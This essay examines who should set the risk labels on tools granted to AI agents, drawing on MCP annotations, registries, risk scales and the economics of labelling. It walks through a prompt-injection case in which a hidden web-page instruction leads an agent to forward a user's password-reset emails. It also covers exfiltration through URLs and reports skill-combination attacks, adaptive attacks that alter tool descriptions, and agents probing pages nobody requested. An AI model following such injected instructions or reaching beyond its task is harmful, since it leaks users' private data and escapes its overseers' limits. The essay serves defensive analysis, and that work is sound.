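# Who should decide the risk level of new actions granted to AI agents

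## How an AI agent gets a new action, and what its risk label controls

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is one operation the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending a payment. Connecting a tool gives the agent a new action and some new capacity for harm. For example, a model that could only draft emails can send them once it has an email tool. Many systems assign the action a risk level, which is a judgement, on a stated scale, of how much harm it could do. The level often determines whether the agent may act immediately or must wait for a person's approval. Today the tool's author or the organisation that deploys the agent usually sets the level, and both benefit when the action runs without restrictions. Marketplaces, makers of the software that runs agents, users, AI reviewers, standards bodies and regulators could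 each take over some or all of the decision.

Most agents discover and call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard dating from November 2024. A tool server is a program that offers one or more tools over this protocol. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop, ChatGPT or the code editor Visual Studio Code. One host can connect to many servers. In an example from the MCP documentation, Visual Studio Code connects to a remote server run by the error-tracking company Sentry and to a local one that handles files on the user's machine. The host merges the tools from all its servers into a single list for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks one from the list as the task requires. The model only produces a request to use the tool. The host intercepts that request,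 forwards it to the right server and returns the result, so it is a natural place to stop an action.

Agents also gain abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. A skill typically uses tools the agent already has. MCP's labels apply to those tools, not to the skill.

### The path of one tool

Suppose a developer writes a server for managing files, and one of its tools, `delete_file`, removes the file at a given path. The developer also writes a definition of the tool, containing a name, a description that the model will read, a schema of the inputs and, optionally, annotations, which are machine-readable labels on how the tool behaves. Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, part of the documentation for a web framework, gives values that would also suit `delete_file` in its example of a tool that deletes a user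 account. The example marks that tool as not read-only, as destructive, and as safe to repeat, because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect.

A tool's name alone does not establish how risky it is. Glama, a public directory of MCP servers, lists more than one tool called `delete_file`. One entry, Glama's *delete_file* for a coding-assistance server, is described as "Deletes a file", but the code moves the file into a trash folder, from which its owner could presumably recover it. The tool's author knows that the action is milder than it sounds, but a deployer who reads only the description does not. A second entry, Glama's *delete_file* for a server named GitHub Prod MCP, removes a file from an online code repository and has no annotations. Glama scores that tool's description 2 out of 5 on behaviour because it omits the permissions the tool needs and whether anyone can reverse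 the deletion.

The developer then publishes the server, and a registry lists it. A registry is a list of available tools with their descriptions and labels, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. A marketplace is a registry whose operator sets conditions for listing and can refuse or remove entries. A deployer, the person or organisation that connects a tool to an agent and sets the rules for its use, finds the server in the registry and adds it to a host. When the host connects, it requests the server's tools, and the server returns their definitions, including the annotations. The label therefore comes from the developer's own program. It can also change later, because the server can notify the host that its tools have changed, and the host will typically fetch the new list.

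The host then reads the label. According to OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT's developer mode, ChatGPT respects the read-only annotation, treats any tool without it as a write action, and by default asks for confirmation before a write action. So when a user asks the agent to clean up old files and the model selects `delete_file`, an approval prompt stops the action until a person allows or refuses it. The user can also have ChatGPT remember the answer. If the tool's author had marked it read-only and the host had relied on that label, the agent would have deleted the files without asking. The label does not change what the code does, so a deployer who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot do something has to get it from something else, such as a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the program can reach.

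Tool authors notice how the risk label affects their users. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor describes enabling ChatGPT's developer mode and finding that every tool on a server for the blogging site dev.to appeared as a write tool, although all of them only fetched data. Taylor fixed this by adding two annotations to each tool. The new labels were accurate and spared users some pointless prompts, but an author whose tool does write data could add the same annotations.

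### Four annotations and their defaults

The March 2025 revision of the MCP specification added annotations. Four of them describe behaviour, and each is either true or false. The meanings below follow *Class ToolAnnotations*, a Model Context Protocol reference page for programmers, and the uses come from a later post by the MCP project.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value a host should assume if it is missing | What a host might do with it |
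|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool only reads. It does not create, update or delete data in any system | False | Skip the approval prompt when true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, as opposed to only adding things | True | Show a warning when true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no additional effect | False | Retry after a failure when true |
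| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content when true |

The second and third matter mainly for tools that are not read-only. None of the four is strictly a risk level, because they do not place actions on a scale. A tool that deletes one draft and a tool that wipes a customer database could carry identical values, so only the host or the deployer can rank one as riskier than the other.

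By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, may do further damage if repeated, and reaches into the outside world. These are the most cautious settings, so if a host honours them, an author's label can only make a tool look safer. This gives authors a reason to mislabel tools under self-classification, where the party that sets an action's risk level gains when the action is allowed. An unlabelled tool triggers some prompts that a false label would remove. The effect is less clear-cut in practice, since the project's post reports that many servers ship without annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

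The Model Context Protocol specification has one rule that addresses false labels, such as an author marking `delete_file` read-only. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. A client is the component inside a host that holds the connection to one server, so in practice the host's maker is responsible for following this rule. The programmers' reference more bluntly tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

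A label's effect depends on which servers count as "trusted". MCP's designers disagreed about what use an untrusted hint has, and the specification left each host to decide how much weight to give a label, based on what the host knows about the server. A carefully designed host could rely on labels from a company's own servers and ignore those from a stranger's. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most hosts do not make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted. A deployer who installs a server may therefore accept its author's labels without looking at them.

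### Public and internal registries

A listing in the official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and others back, establishes who published a tool such as `delete_file` but not what the tool does. The registry stores metadata, such as a server's name, description and location, while the code is hosted elsewhere. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a publisher has to prove ownership of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that build on its data, although its maintainers can remove spam and malicious servers by hand. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* describes the contents as "self-reported information". The protocol's guide for aggregators suggests that marketplaces add user ratings and the results of security scans.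 Unless a marketplace adds information of this kind, it passes on the publisher's description and labels unexamined.

The official registry does not accept private servers. Its guidance is for companies to run their own registries for them, where the deployer can do the classifying. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that a company keep a central registry of approved tools and block everything else by default. Each tool should have documented security boundaries, the permissions it requires, a classification of the data it handles and a current vulnerability assessment. Pinterest has a similar system. ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* reports that only servers in the company's own registry count as approved for production, and that each entry identifies the team that owns the server.

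The deployer can also overrule the label inside the host. According to Anthropic's training material for administrators, an organisation can set the write and delete tools of a connector (a link between Claude and an outside service) to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For `delete_file`, that setting matters more than anything the author wrote, but it still depends on someone having sorted the tools into reading, writing and deleting.

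An internal registry does not guarantee that anyone reviews new tools. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes a registry product for companies in which the administrator chooses manual review or automatic approval for new entries. Under automatic approval, the publisher, a colleague who built the tool and wants others to use it, is in much the same position as an author on the public registry. Tools can also arrive by several routes at once. Microsoft's guidance lists three for its own platform: Microsoft activates servers in its catalogue, outside vendors publish theirs, and internal teams build custom ones. It warns that without a formal approval policy, nobody coordinates these routes.

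### How many actions need a level

The best count of public tools is in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. Stein gathered MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a large registry, and discarded entries that were not working definitions of servers. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

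Action tools made up 36% of the total, or about 64,000. A false read-only label would do the most direct damage on these tools. The total had grown from roughly 4,900 in January 2025, an average of more than 400 new public tools a day over thirteen months. People could perhaps review that many. At ten minutes a tool, nine or ten reviewers working full days could keep up with the average. But ten minutes is probably too short for reading code, and the estimate excludes updates to existing tools, which Stein did not track, as well as private tools. The numbers have presumably grown since. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits above 400 million in July, four times the level at the start of the year.

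The mix of tools people download has changed more than the mix available. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the rise. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

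The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers, and they record installations, not calls. Each installation counts as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a file server to read documents also adds to the tally for `delete_file`. I would not read much into the exact percentages, but a shift this large is hard to explain by the counting method alone, since the method was the same throughout.

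### Who could decide

Eight parties could plausibly set, or help set, the risk level of a tool like `delete_file`. They differ in what they can see and in how a wrong level would harm them.

| Party | What it knows about the tool | What it gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The code and its intended use, but not where the tool will run or beside which other tools | Gains users when the tool runs without prompts; risks its reputation if the tool does harm |
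| Deployer | Its own data, accounts and connected tools, but often not the code | Saves labour when the agent works unattended; bears much of the damage when it goes wrong |
| Marketplace operator | The listing, the code if it asks for it, and many similar tools to compare | Gains from a large catalogue; pays for reviews and suffers from bad entries |
| Host maker | The actual call, with its inputs, and what else the agent has done in the session | Loses users if prompts are constant; takes some of the blame for harm done in its product |
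| User | The purpose of the task and what the file is worth | Loses time to every prompt, and may lose the file without one |
| AI reviewer | Whatever code, description or call someone gives it | Has no money at stake, but works to the instructions of whoever runs it |
| Standards body | Tools in general, and no particular tool | Gains from wide adoption; its members may sell the products its rules affect |
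| Regulator | Incidents and patterns across the market, but rarely one tool's code | Earns nothing from the action; answers to the public for harm and for needless burdens |

The author does know more about the action than others do, but this advantage may be shrinking, because someone who had a coding agent write `delete_file` may never have read the code closely. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026.

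Deployers want different things. According to the Model Context Protocol project, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want more annotations than currently exist. Users have the most direct interest in a correct risk level but little information to judge it by. When the project surveyed the field, nearly a year after the annotations appeared, no host displayed them in its approval prompts.

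At least one catalogue already uses AI reviewers. Docker, which distributes packaged software, has an AI agent review the security of each new local server and each proposed update, with humans in charge of the process. An interest group on Model Context Protocol annotations evaluates proposals for new labels, but it can only make recommendations. Its participants include Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies build both hosts and servers, so they have reasons to want informative labels but also labels that are easy to satisfy. Regulators have mostly limited themselves to monitoring so far. Stein's count of payment tools was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, which could show them that such tools were multiplying but not whether any one of them had the right label.

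## What a risk level measures, and when one label is not enough

Whoever sets a tool's risk level has to judge at least four things about the action: whether anyone can undo it, how broad its scope is (from a single file to a whole company), how sensitive the data is, and how it affects outsiders, such as the person who receives an email the agent sends.

An action can be high risk by one measure and low risk by another. Wiping a test database is irreversible but may harm nobody. Looking up a patient's medical record changes nothing, but it gives private data to a model that may pass it on. MCP's read-only annotation would be accurate for a tool that fetches such records, so a host that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools would let the agent fetch them without approval.

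### Three working scales

*Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates 6,108 tools from two research collections on five risk levels, considering scope, reversibility and data sensitivity. Level 1 covers tools that only read data and involve nothing sensitive. Level 2 covers minor reversible actions and non-sensitive personal data, and level 3 covers sensitive data and lasting changes. Level 4 covers irreversible actions and system-level permissions. Level 5 covers large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe privacy loss, and only six tools received that rating. A search system uses the ratings to try to favour safer tools when it picks a handful to offer an agent for each task.

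*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway, a server that sits between agents and an application and checks every request. Tools fall into three risk tiers. Low-risk tools typically only read data or make trivially reversible changes. Medium-risk tools make changes that should be reversible or bounded, while high-risk tools include destructive writes and bulk exports. By default, every write becomes a draft for a person to approve, whatever its tier. The application's operator can allow automatic execution for a limited time, but a high-risk action then also needs a written justification.

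Organisations can use the third scale to rate whole agents they have built. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk. An agent with no 3s is medium-risk if it has any 2s and low-risk if every score is 1. The framework also averages the twelve scores, which is meant to separate medium from low, but the average never changes the result.

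This rule is cautious, but it does not distinguish well between agents. Of the seven example agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are high-risk and none is low-risk. Agents that use outside tools are generally high-risk because they reach third-party systems and can leak data in several ways. Once an agent is in the top tier, adding another dangerous tool cannot raise its tier, so the tier is little help in deciding whether to grant that tool.

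The same action can get different ratings on the three scales. The table below applies their definitions to four examples. For TrustX, it shows the lowest tier an agent can have if it is able to take the action.

| Action | Five-level rubric | OpenPort | TrustX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a file | Level 4 | High | High |
| Move a file to a trash folder | Level 2 | Low or medium | Medium |
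| Read one patient's record | Level 3 | Low | High |
| Email one outsider | Level 4, if an email counts as irreversible | Medium | High |

Reading the patient's record is low, medium or high risk depending on the scale. OpenPort rates it low, but it also restricts reading through permissions and by removing sensitive fields, and uses risk tiers mainly for writes. A registry that copied only the "low" label would lose those protections. The email is hard to place because none of the scales rates the effect on outsiders separately.

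### How far raters agree

Li and colleagues had three language models rate each tool's risk from its name and description. The researchers set the level themselves for the 777 tools on which the models differed by two or more levels. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the models was 0.856 for the collection with standardised descriptions and 0.523 for the one with more varied and abstract descriptions. Clearer descriptions might therefore improve agreement more than a finer scale would. Because a tool's developers write its description, they influence its rating even when someone else sets it.

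A human expert then rated 150 of the tools without seeing the final labels. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. But about 62% of all the tools are labeled level 1, so a rater who marked every tool level 1 could expect slightly more exact matches. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.362, where 1 is perfect. Most of the wide disagreements were over tools whose descriptions were vague about what personal, financial or health data they reached, and the expert rated these tools more cautiously. Because only one person rated the tools, the test cannot measure how much people agree with each other.

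Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the TrustX rubric differently, and one of their own examples illustrates the problem. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments. The rubric assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions, but their example scores 1 on that dimension, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. The example is therefore rated medium-risk, when a 3 would have made it high-risk. They present the scores as illustrative, but a company rating its own payments agent would have a reason to choose the lower score.

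### One tool, many possible actions

Some tools have no single risk level. A general `api_request` tool sends whatever request the agent composes, so one call might check the weather and the next might delete a customer's account. A shell tool, which runs typed commands on a computer, can do even more. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that checks such commands before they run. One layer sorts them into nine classes with weights from 0 to 1. Listing files has a weight of 0, copying them 0.15, downloading 0.40, changing permissions 0.75 and erasing a disk 1. A command's name is not always enough to judge its risk. For example, `find` normally searches for files, but with an extra option it can launch other programs.

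A fixed label on the shell tool will be wrong for many of its calls. If the label reflects the worst case, the user gets a prompt every time the agent lists some files, and will probably start approving without reading. If it reflects the typical case, the agent can erase a disk without asking. Even a list that rates individual commands will leave some out. *CARE* gives a command it does not recognise a weight of 0.35, which is lower than the weight for an ordinary download, whereas MCP's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as the worst case.

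Labels that ignore the task can also keep an agent from getting tools it needs. In one of the two collections, Li and colleagues compared a search that considered only relevance with one that also used predicted risk and limited how many risky tools it could offer. In the second search, 7.3% of the tools offered were at level 3 or above, down from 18.8% in the first. But when a task needed such a tool, the second search offered a suitable one 39.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the first.

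The alternative is to judge each call. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes a system that does this to decide whether a small model's next step should go to a stronger model. The system scores the tool and its arguments together, because one wrong identifier or destructive argument can ruin a task. In a test of 52 steps, wrong actions in the riskier tiers fell from eight to two when the system passed about 31% of steps to the stronger model. These numbers are small. The system also considered how uncertain the small model was, so the risk tiers account for only part of the drop.

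OpenPort keeps its fixed tiers but adds a check on individual calls. Before a high-risk action, the agent can request a "preflight", in which the server works out what this particular call would do and returns a fingerprint:

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x is its inputs and I(t, x) is the server's summary of the impact. C puts these in a standard form, and H is a hash function, which turns text into a short code that changes if the text does. If the operator requires a preflight, the server runs the action automatically only if the fingerprint matches. An agent that obtained a fingerprint for deleting one record could not use it to delete a thousand. An optional extension also checks that the data did not change while the request waited for approval.

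### One tool, different deployments

A tool's author often cannot know what it will reach, so MCP's open-world annotation is hard to set correctly. Model Context Protocol notes that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. A tool that searches support tickets looks internal to the company that installs it, but customers write the tickets, so an attacker could write one too. Likewise, `delete_file` is far less dangerous in a scratch folder than on the machine that runs a company's website.

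The deployer knows more about these things but has limited ways to express what it knows. A company that runs both the server and the host can attach its own labels in a spare metadata field, but hosts made by others will ignore labels they do not recognise.

### Harmless tools in a harmful combination

Suppose an agent has three tools: `search_emails`, a web reader and `send_message`. A user asks it to summarise a supplier's web page, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to find the user's password-reset emails and forward them to an outside address. The agent reads the page, searches the mailbox and sends the message. Each tool has worked as described, and each label may be accurate. If the host skips approval prompts for read-only tools, the user sees a prompt only before the message is sent, or none if they have already allowed `send_message` permanently.

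*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together make this attack possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attack uses prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions an attacker has placed in content it reads. It works because models cannot reliably tell such instructions from the user's own.

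| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | Yes | Yes, since anyone can email the user | No |
| Web reader | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent can choose the address |
| `send_message` | No | No | Yes |

Removing `send_message` might not prevent a leak. A web reader can send data out by requesting a URL that contains it, so the first two tools may already be enough. A single tool server can be enough too. Willison cites GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone might have written, read private code, and publish what it found there.

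Single servers of this kind seem to be rare. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 MCP servers had at least one tool that could play a part in a similar three-step attack, but only two servers could carry out all the steps alone, so reviewing servers one at a time would miss most of the danger. In a small example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), one tool reads a database and another updates projects on GitHub. Each passes ToolGuardian's vetting because it cannot both read sensitive data and send it out. Its policy stops them only at run time, when the agent uses them in an order that would carry data from the database to GitHub.

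In experiments, two skills together can be far more dangerous than either one alone. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested pairs of skills in which one found concrete targets and the other acted on them. Attacks never succeeded with the first skill alone, and succeeded 1.4% of the time on average with the second alone. With both, the success rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4 but was lower for some other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports a similar split among Claude models given a risky chain of skills. Haiku issued the whole chain, Opus 4.7 did only the download, and Sonnet refused. A combination's rating therefore also depends on which model runs the agent.

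No registry could rate every combination in advance, since Stein's 177,436 public tools would make about 15.7 billion pairs alone. A host can more practically check combinations itself if each tool's capabilities are labeled. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a proposal of this kind by Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and the agent avoids mixing the two. This requires only two yes-or-no answers per tool, but applied strictly it would rule out an assistant that reads and replies to email, which is a large part of what people want from one. A host could instead restrict `send_message` only after the agent has read something untrusted.

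Users are poorly placed to do this checking. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system for everyday work. Malicious instructions in any one of these could then make the agent pull data from the others. Developers may weigh that risk when they add a tool, but a non-technical user may not realise it exists.

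### Setting limits for each task

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting limits for each task instead of a risk level for each tool. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits it contains. A limit can fix a value, such as the recipient of an email, or cap a single action or a total, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in all. The model also matches the request to a category of past tasks. RATION then uses logs of ordinary runs in that category to set a list of permitted tools and ceilings on the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each ceiling is the 95th percentile of those runs, so about one ordinary run in twenty would exceed it.

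A program with fixed rules then checks every call and blocks any that break a stated limit or use a tool not on the list. If a call would exceed a ceiling, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that ceiling by half. RATION tracks each quantity separately and does not combine them into a single score. The running totals can catch harm that no single call reveals, such as when an agent restarts a service so often that it is never available.

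Suppose the user in the earlier example had asked the agent to send the summary to a colleague. RATION would allow `send_message` only to that colleague and would block `search_emails` unless past summarising tasks had used it, so the hidden instruction would probably fail at both points.

Du and colleagues tested the system against prompt injection on four benchmarks. On the hardest, DTap, attacks succeeded in 38.7% of runs without a defence and 16.5% with RATION. Without attacks, agents completed about 80% of their tasks with or without RATION. On the other three benchmarks, RATION cut attack success rates from between 47% and 63% to at most 1.4%. A simpler defence that only filtered the available tools reduced attack success on DTap further, to 11.2%, but agents then completed only 29% of their ordinary tasks.

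Much of the gain came from limits in the user's own request. On AgentDyn, one of the other benchmarks, these limits alone reduced attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, and adding the tool list and ceilings reduced it to 1.4%. No author or marketplace could have supplied the user's limits in advance. RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In ten of 12 tasks where a requested web page was missing, undefended agents did something unsafe, typically probing other pages that nobody had asked for, while agents with RATION did nothing unsafe in any of the 12.

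RATION has clear weak points. In DTap's medical tasks, it cut attack success only from 48.5% to 39.4%. It needs logs of similar tasks, and it has less information to use when a tool accepts free-form commands. It also relies on tool descriptions being accurate. When attackers could adapt to the defence in DTap's telecom tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, and every successful adaptive attack involved an altered description. Restoring the original descriptions cut the rate to 1.2%. That works against an intruder who tampers with a description, but not against an author who wrote a misleading one.

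### What can be known at registration

When a tool is registered, before any agent has used it, a reviewer with the code can establish some facts about it. These include whether the tool can write or delete, whether deleted items are recoverable, what permissions it needs, and whether it can accept free-form commands, bring in outside text or send data out. These findings apply to one version of the code, so an update can make them wrong.

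When a deployer connects the tool, they can also see whose accounts it will use, how sensitive the data in those accounts are, what counts as external, which other tools are present and which model runs the agent. Other facts become known only as the agent works: the arguments of a call, what the user wants from this task, what untrusted content the agent has already read and how many similar actions it has taken.

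Tool authors can let reviewers rate some actions earlier by splitting up a tool. If `api_request` becomes one tool that looks up an account and another that deletes it, a reviewer can rate each at registration. Labels could also be added later, when a tool responds. According to Model Context Protocol, the agenda of the interest group on MCP annotations includes whether tool responses should carry them too, and whether a host should evaluate some of them at run time. A label on a response could flag a particular email as coming from a stranger, which a label on `search_emails` can't do in advance.

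## Incentives to label an action below its real risk

An author who knows exactly what a tool does may still gain by labelling it too low. Suppose a tool changes data and its author is considering marking it read-only. The false label removes approval prompts, which is worth g to the author each month. Each month there is a probability p that someone discovers the false label, and the author then loses L, through removal from a marketplace, departing customers or a fine. The missing prompts also cause extra harm with an expected cost of H a month, and the author bears a share s of it. The low label pays when

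g > pL + sH

In an example with invented numbers, agents call the tool 10,000 times a month, users abandon 5% of those calls at the prompt, and the author earns $0.10 per completed call. Removing the prompt would recover 500 calls a month, so g = $50. If discovery costs the author L = $1,000 and the author bears none of the harm (s = 0), a 2% monthly chance of discovery (p) costs $20 a month on average, so the false label leaves the author $30 ahead. The label loses money if p is above 5%. At 2%, discovery takes 50 months on average, by which time the author has earned an extra $2,500 and stands to lose $1,000.

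This author bears none of the harm, H, because s is zero, so the size of H doesn't affect the author's profit. If the missing prompts did $400 of damage a month, the author would still make $30. If the author had to pay for 7.5% of that damage, the profit would be gone.

The table changes one or two of the invented numbers at a time and keeps s at zero.

| Case | g | L | Monthly chance of discovery above which a low label stops paying |
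|---|---|---|---|
| The author above | $50 | $1,000 | 5% |
| An anonymous author who can republish under a new name for $40 | $50 | $40 | None: it pays even with certain discovery |
| A company with $100,000 of business at stake | $50 | $100,000 | 0.05% |
| The same company with a million calls a month | $5,000 | $100,000 | 5% |
| The first author, when hosts honour the label 40% of the time | $20 | $1,000 | 2% |

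The incentive to under-label depends on the ratio of g to L, so a large company is not automatically more honest than a small one. A fixed fine would deter an obscure tool's author but barely affect a popular tool's author. The model also fits poorly when an author wants to steal data, because g is then the value of the data, and there may be no plausible L large enough to deter them.

### What a prompt costs

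Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that g is above zero. In the thread *Feature Request*, one business user calls constant allow-or-deny prompts "a deal-breaker" for tools that only run queries. In *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission*, a developer reports that new prompts have disrupted a client's work with a tool the client had long used. These complaints can't show how large g is, because people who don't mind prompts have little reason to post.

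A low label could also get a tool access it would otherwise be denied. Tade95, in *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*, asks how to get write tools working in a business workspace where ChatGPT blocks them. If an accurate label would stop a tool from running and a false one would get it through, g is the tool's whole income, which is $1,000 a month in the example. The false label would then be profitable at any p below 100%.

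Hosts can reduce g without catching developers who mislabel their tools. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer asks why ChatGPT keeps prompting for tools with correct read-only labels. Someone, apparently from OpenAI staff, replies that the label doesn't automatically exempt a tool. A model decides when to prompt based on the whole conversation, because a tool that only reads can still leak data to its server. Developers in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored* report a similar experience and find it tedious. Their frustration is understandable, but the policy also removes much of the reward for a false label, which benefits a developer only if the host skips a prompt because of it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) makes the related point that an annotation protects a user only if the host prompts because of it.

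### Deployers

The same inequality applies to a deployer, but the quantities differ, and g is mostly staff time saved. Suppose a support team's agent edits customer accounts 2,000 times a month and each approval takes 15 seconds. At $60 an hour, letting the tool run without approval saves $500 a month. Suppose removing approval also causes $2,000 of expected harm a month, of which 10% falls on the team's own budget, and there is a 5% chance of an internal audit that would cost the team $1,000. The team then expects to lose $250 and save $500, so it removes the approval step.

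The company as a whole might disagree. If it bears 60% of the harm, through other departments' repair work and refunds, it loses $1,200 to save $500. If it could shift 80% of the harm onto customers, it would lose only $400 and side with the team. Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop bears nearly all the harm from a deleted file, so they have little reason to deliberately underrate that risk. They bear much less of the harm when the agent emails a stranger.

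Outsiders also have a harder time catching a deployer than a tool's author. Anyone with a tool's code can compare it with the author's label, but a company's approval settings are usually visible only inside the company. Removing prompts also doesn't always mean under-classifying an action. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a user who approves every update to a project-planning workspace asks for narrower permissions, such as allowing bulk updates for the next 30 minutes. That would save most of the same time while keeping the updates labeled as write actions.

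### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such claims are informative with the example of a worker, Sally, who tells a company how able she is. If a demanding job suits her only when her ability is high, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim. A tool's author who wants it to run without prompts, whatever it does, is like Sally in the second case. A team that builds a tool for its own data is closer to the first.

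An unverifiable claim can carry limited information when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that the sender can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

A small version of their model shows why. Suppose a tool's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The host wants its level of caution to match the risk, while the author wants it lower by an amount b. Both dislike caution that is too high or too low by their own standard. There are two labels, "low" for risks up to some cut-off c and "high" for the rest. A host that understands the author's motives sets its caution at the average risk in each band, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". An author whose tool sits exactly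 at the cut-off must be indifferent between the labels, so the caution that author wants, c − b, lies halfway between the two:

c − b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

c = ½ + 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. A tool with a risk of 0.6 gets the same label as a harmless one, and "high" covers only the most dangerous 30%. A finer scale would not help, because at this value of b authors' labels would still distinguish at most two bands of risk. Once b reaches 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1 and the labels carry no information.

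The host in this model treats a "low" label as a risk of 0.35, not zero. A host that takes the label literally does worse. The host could also ignore the label, which Farrell and Rabin note is always a rational response if the sender's words are unrelated to the truth. According to the Model Context Protocol post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had a similar doubt about untrusted annotations.

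### Claims that someone can check

If sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, however, they end up disclosing their products' quality. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says only that there are at least six, buyers infer exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they infer an empty box. Every seller with any apples therefore reports the full number, a result known as "unraveling".

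Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never gives a report that makes buyers think less of the product than the full facts would. Buyers who understand his motives do not overestimate quality on average, so no report can make them think more of it either. They therefore end up knowing everything relevant.

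MCP's cautious defaults for unlabelled tools resemble these suspicious buyers, and Taylor responded as the theory predicts, by adding accurate labels. But unravelling depends on false statements being impossible. If an author can type a false value, suspicion of missing labels leads authors to add more labels but doesn't make those labels accurate.

Even when the seller cannot lie, Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. If the buyer can take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always picks the most favourable ones. A user looking at an approval prompt probably takes in very few facts.

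Grossman also considers qualities that are impractical to verify. A car's construction is hard to judge, but anyone can see that it has broken down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a claim about quality. A tool's author could similarly promise to pay for files that a supposedly read-only tool deletes. Grossman assumes, however, that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the car's quality. The chance that an agent does damage also depends on the model, the user and the other tools present, so tool authors might reasonably refuse to insure against it.

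A tool label falls between the two cases. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who can lie but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, for example because of random audits. Nearly every sender then exaggerates. Developers of risky tools would likewise claim that their tools are somewhat safer than they are, and a host could still tell those tools apart by allowing for the exaggeration. But the safest tools would share the top label with some that do not deserve it. A developer who labeled a tool truthfully would be at a disadvantage, because the host would discount that label too. As the penalty for lying rises, labels approach the truth.

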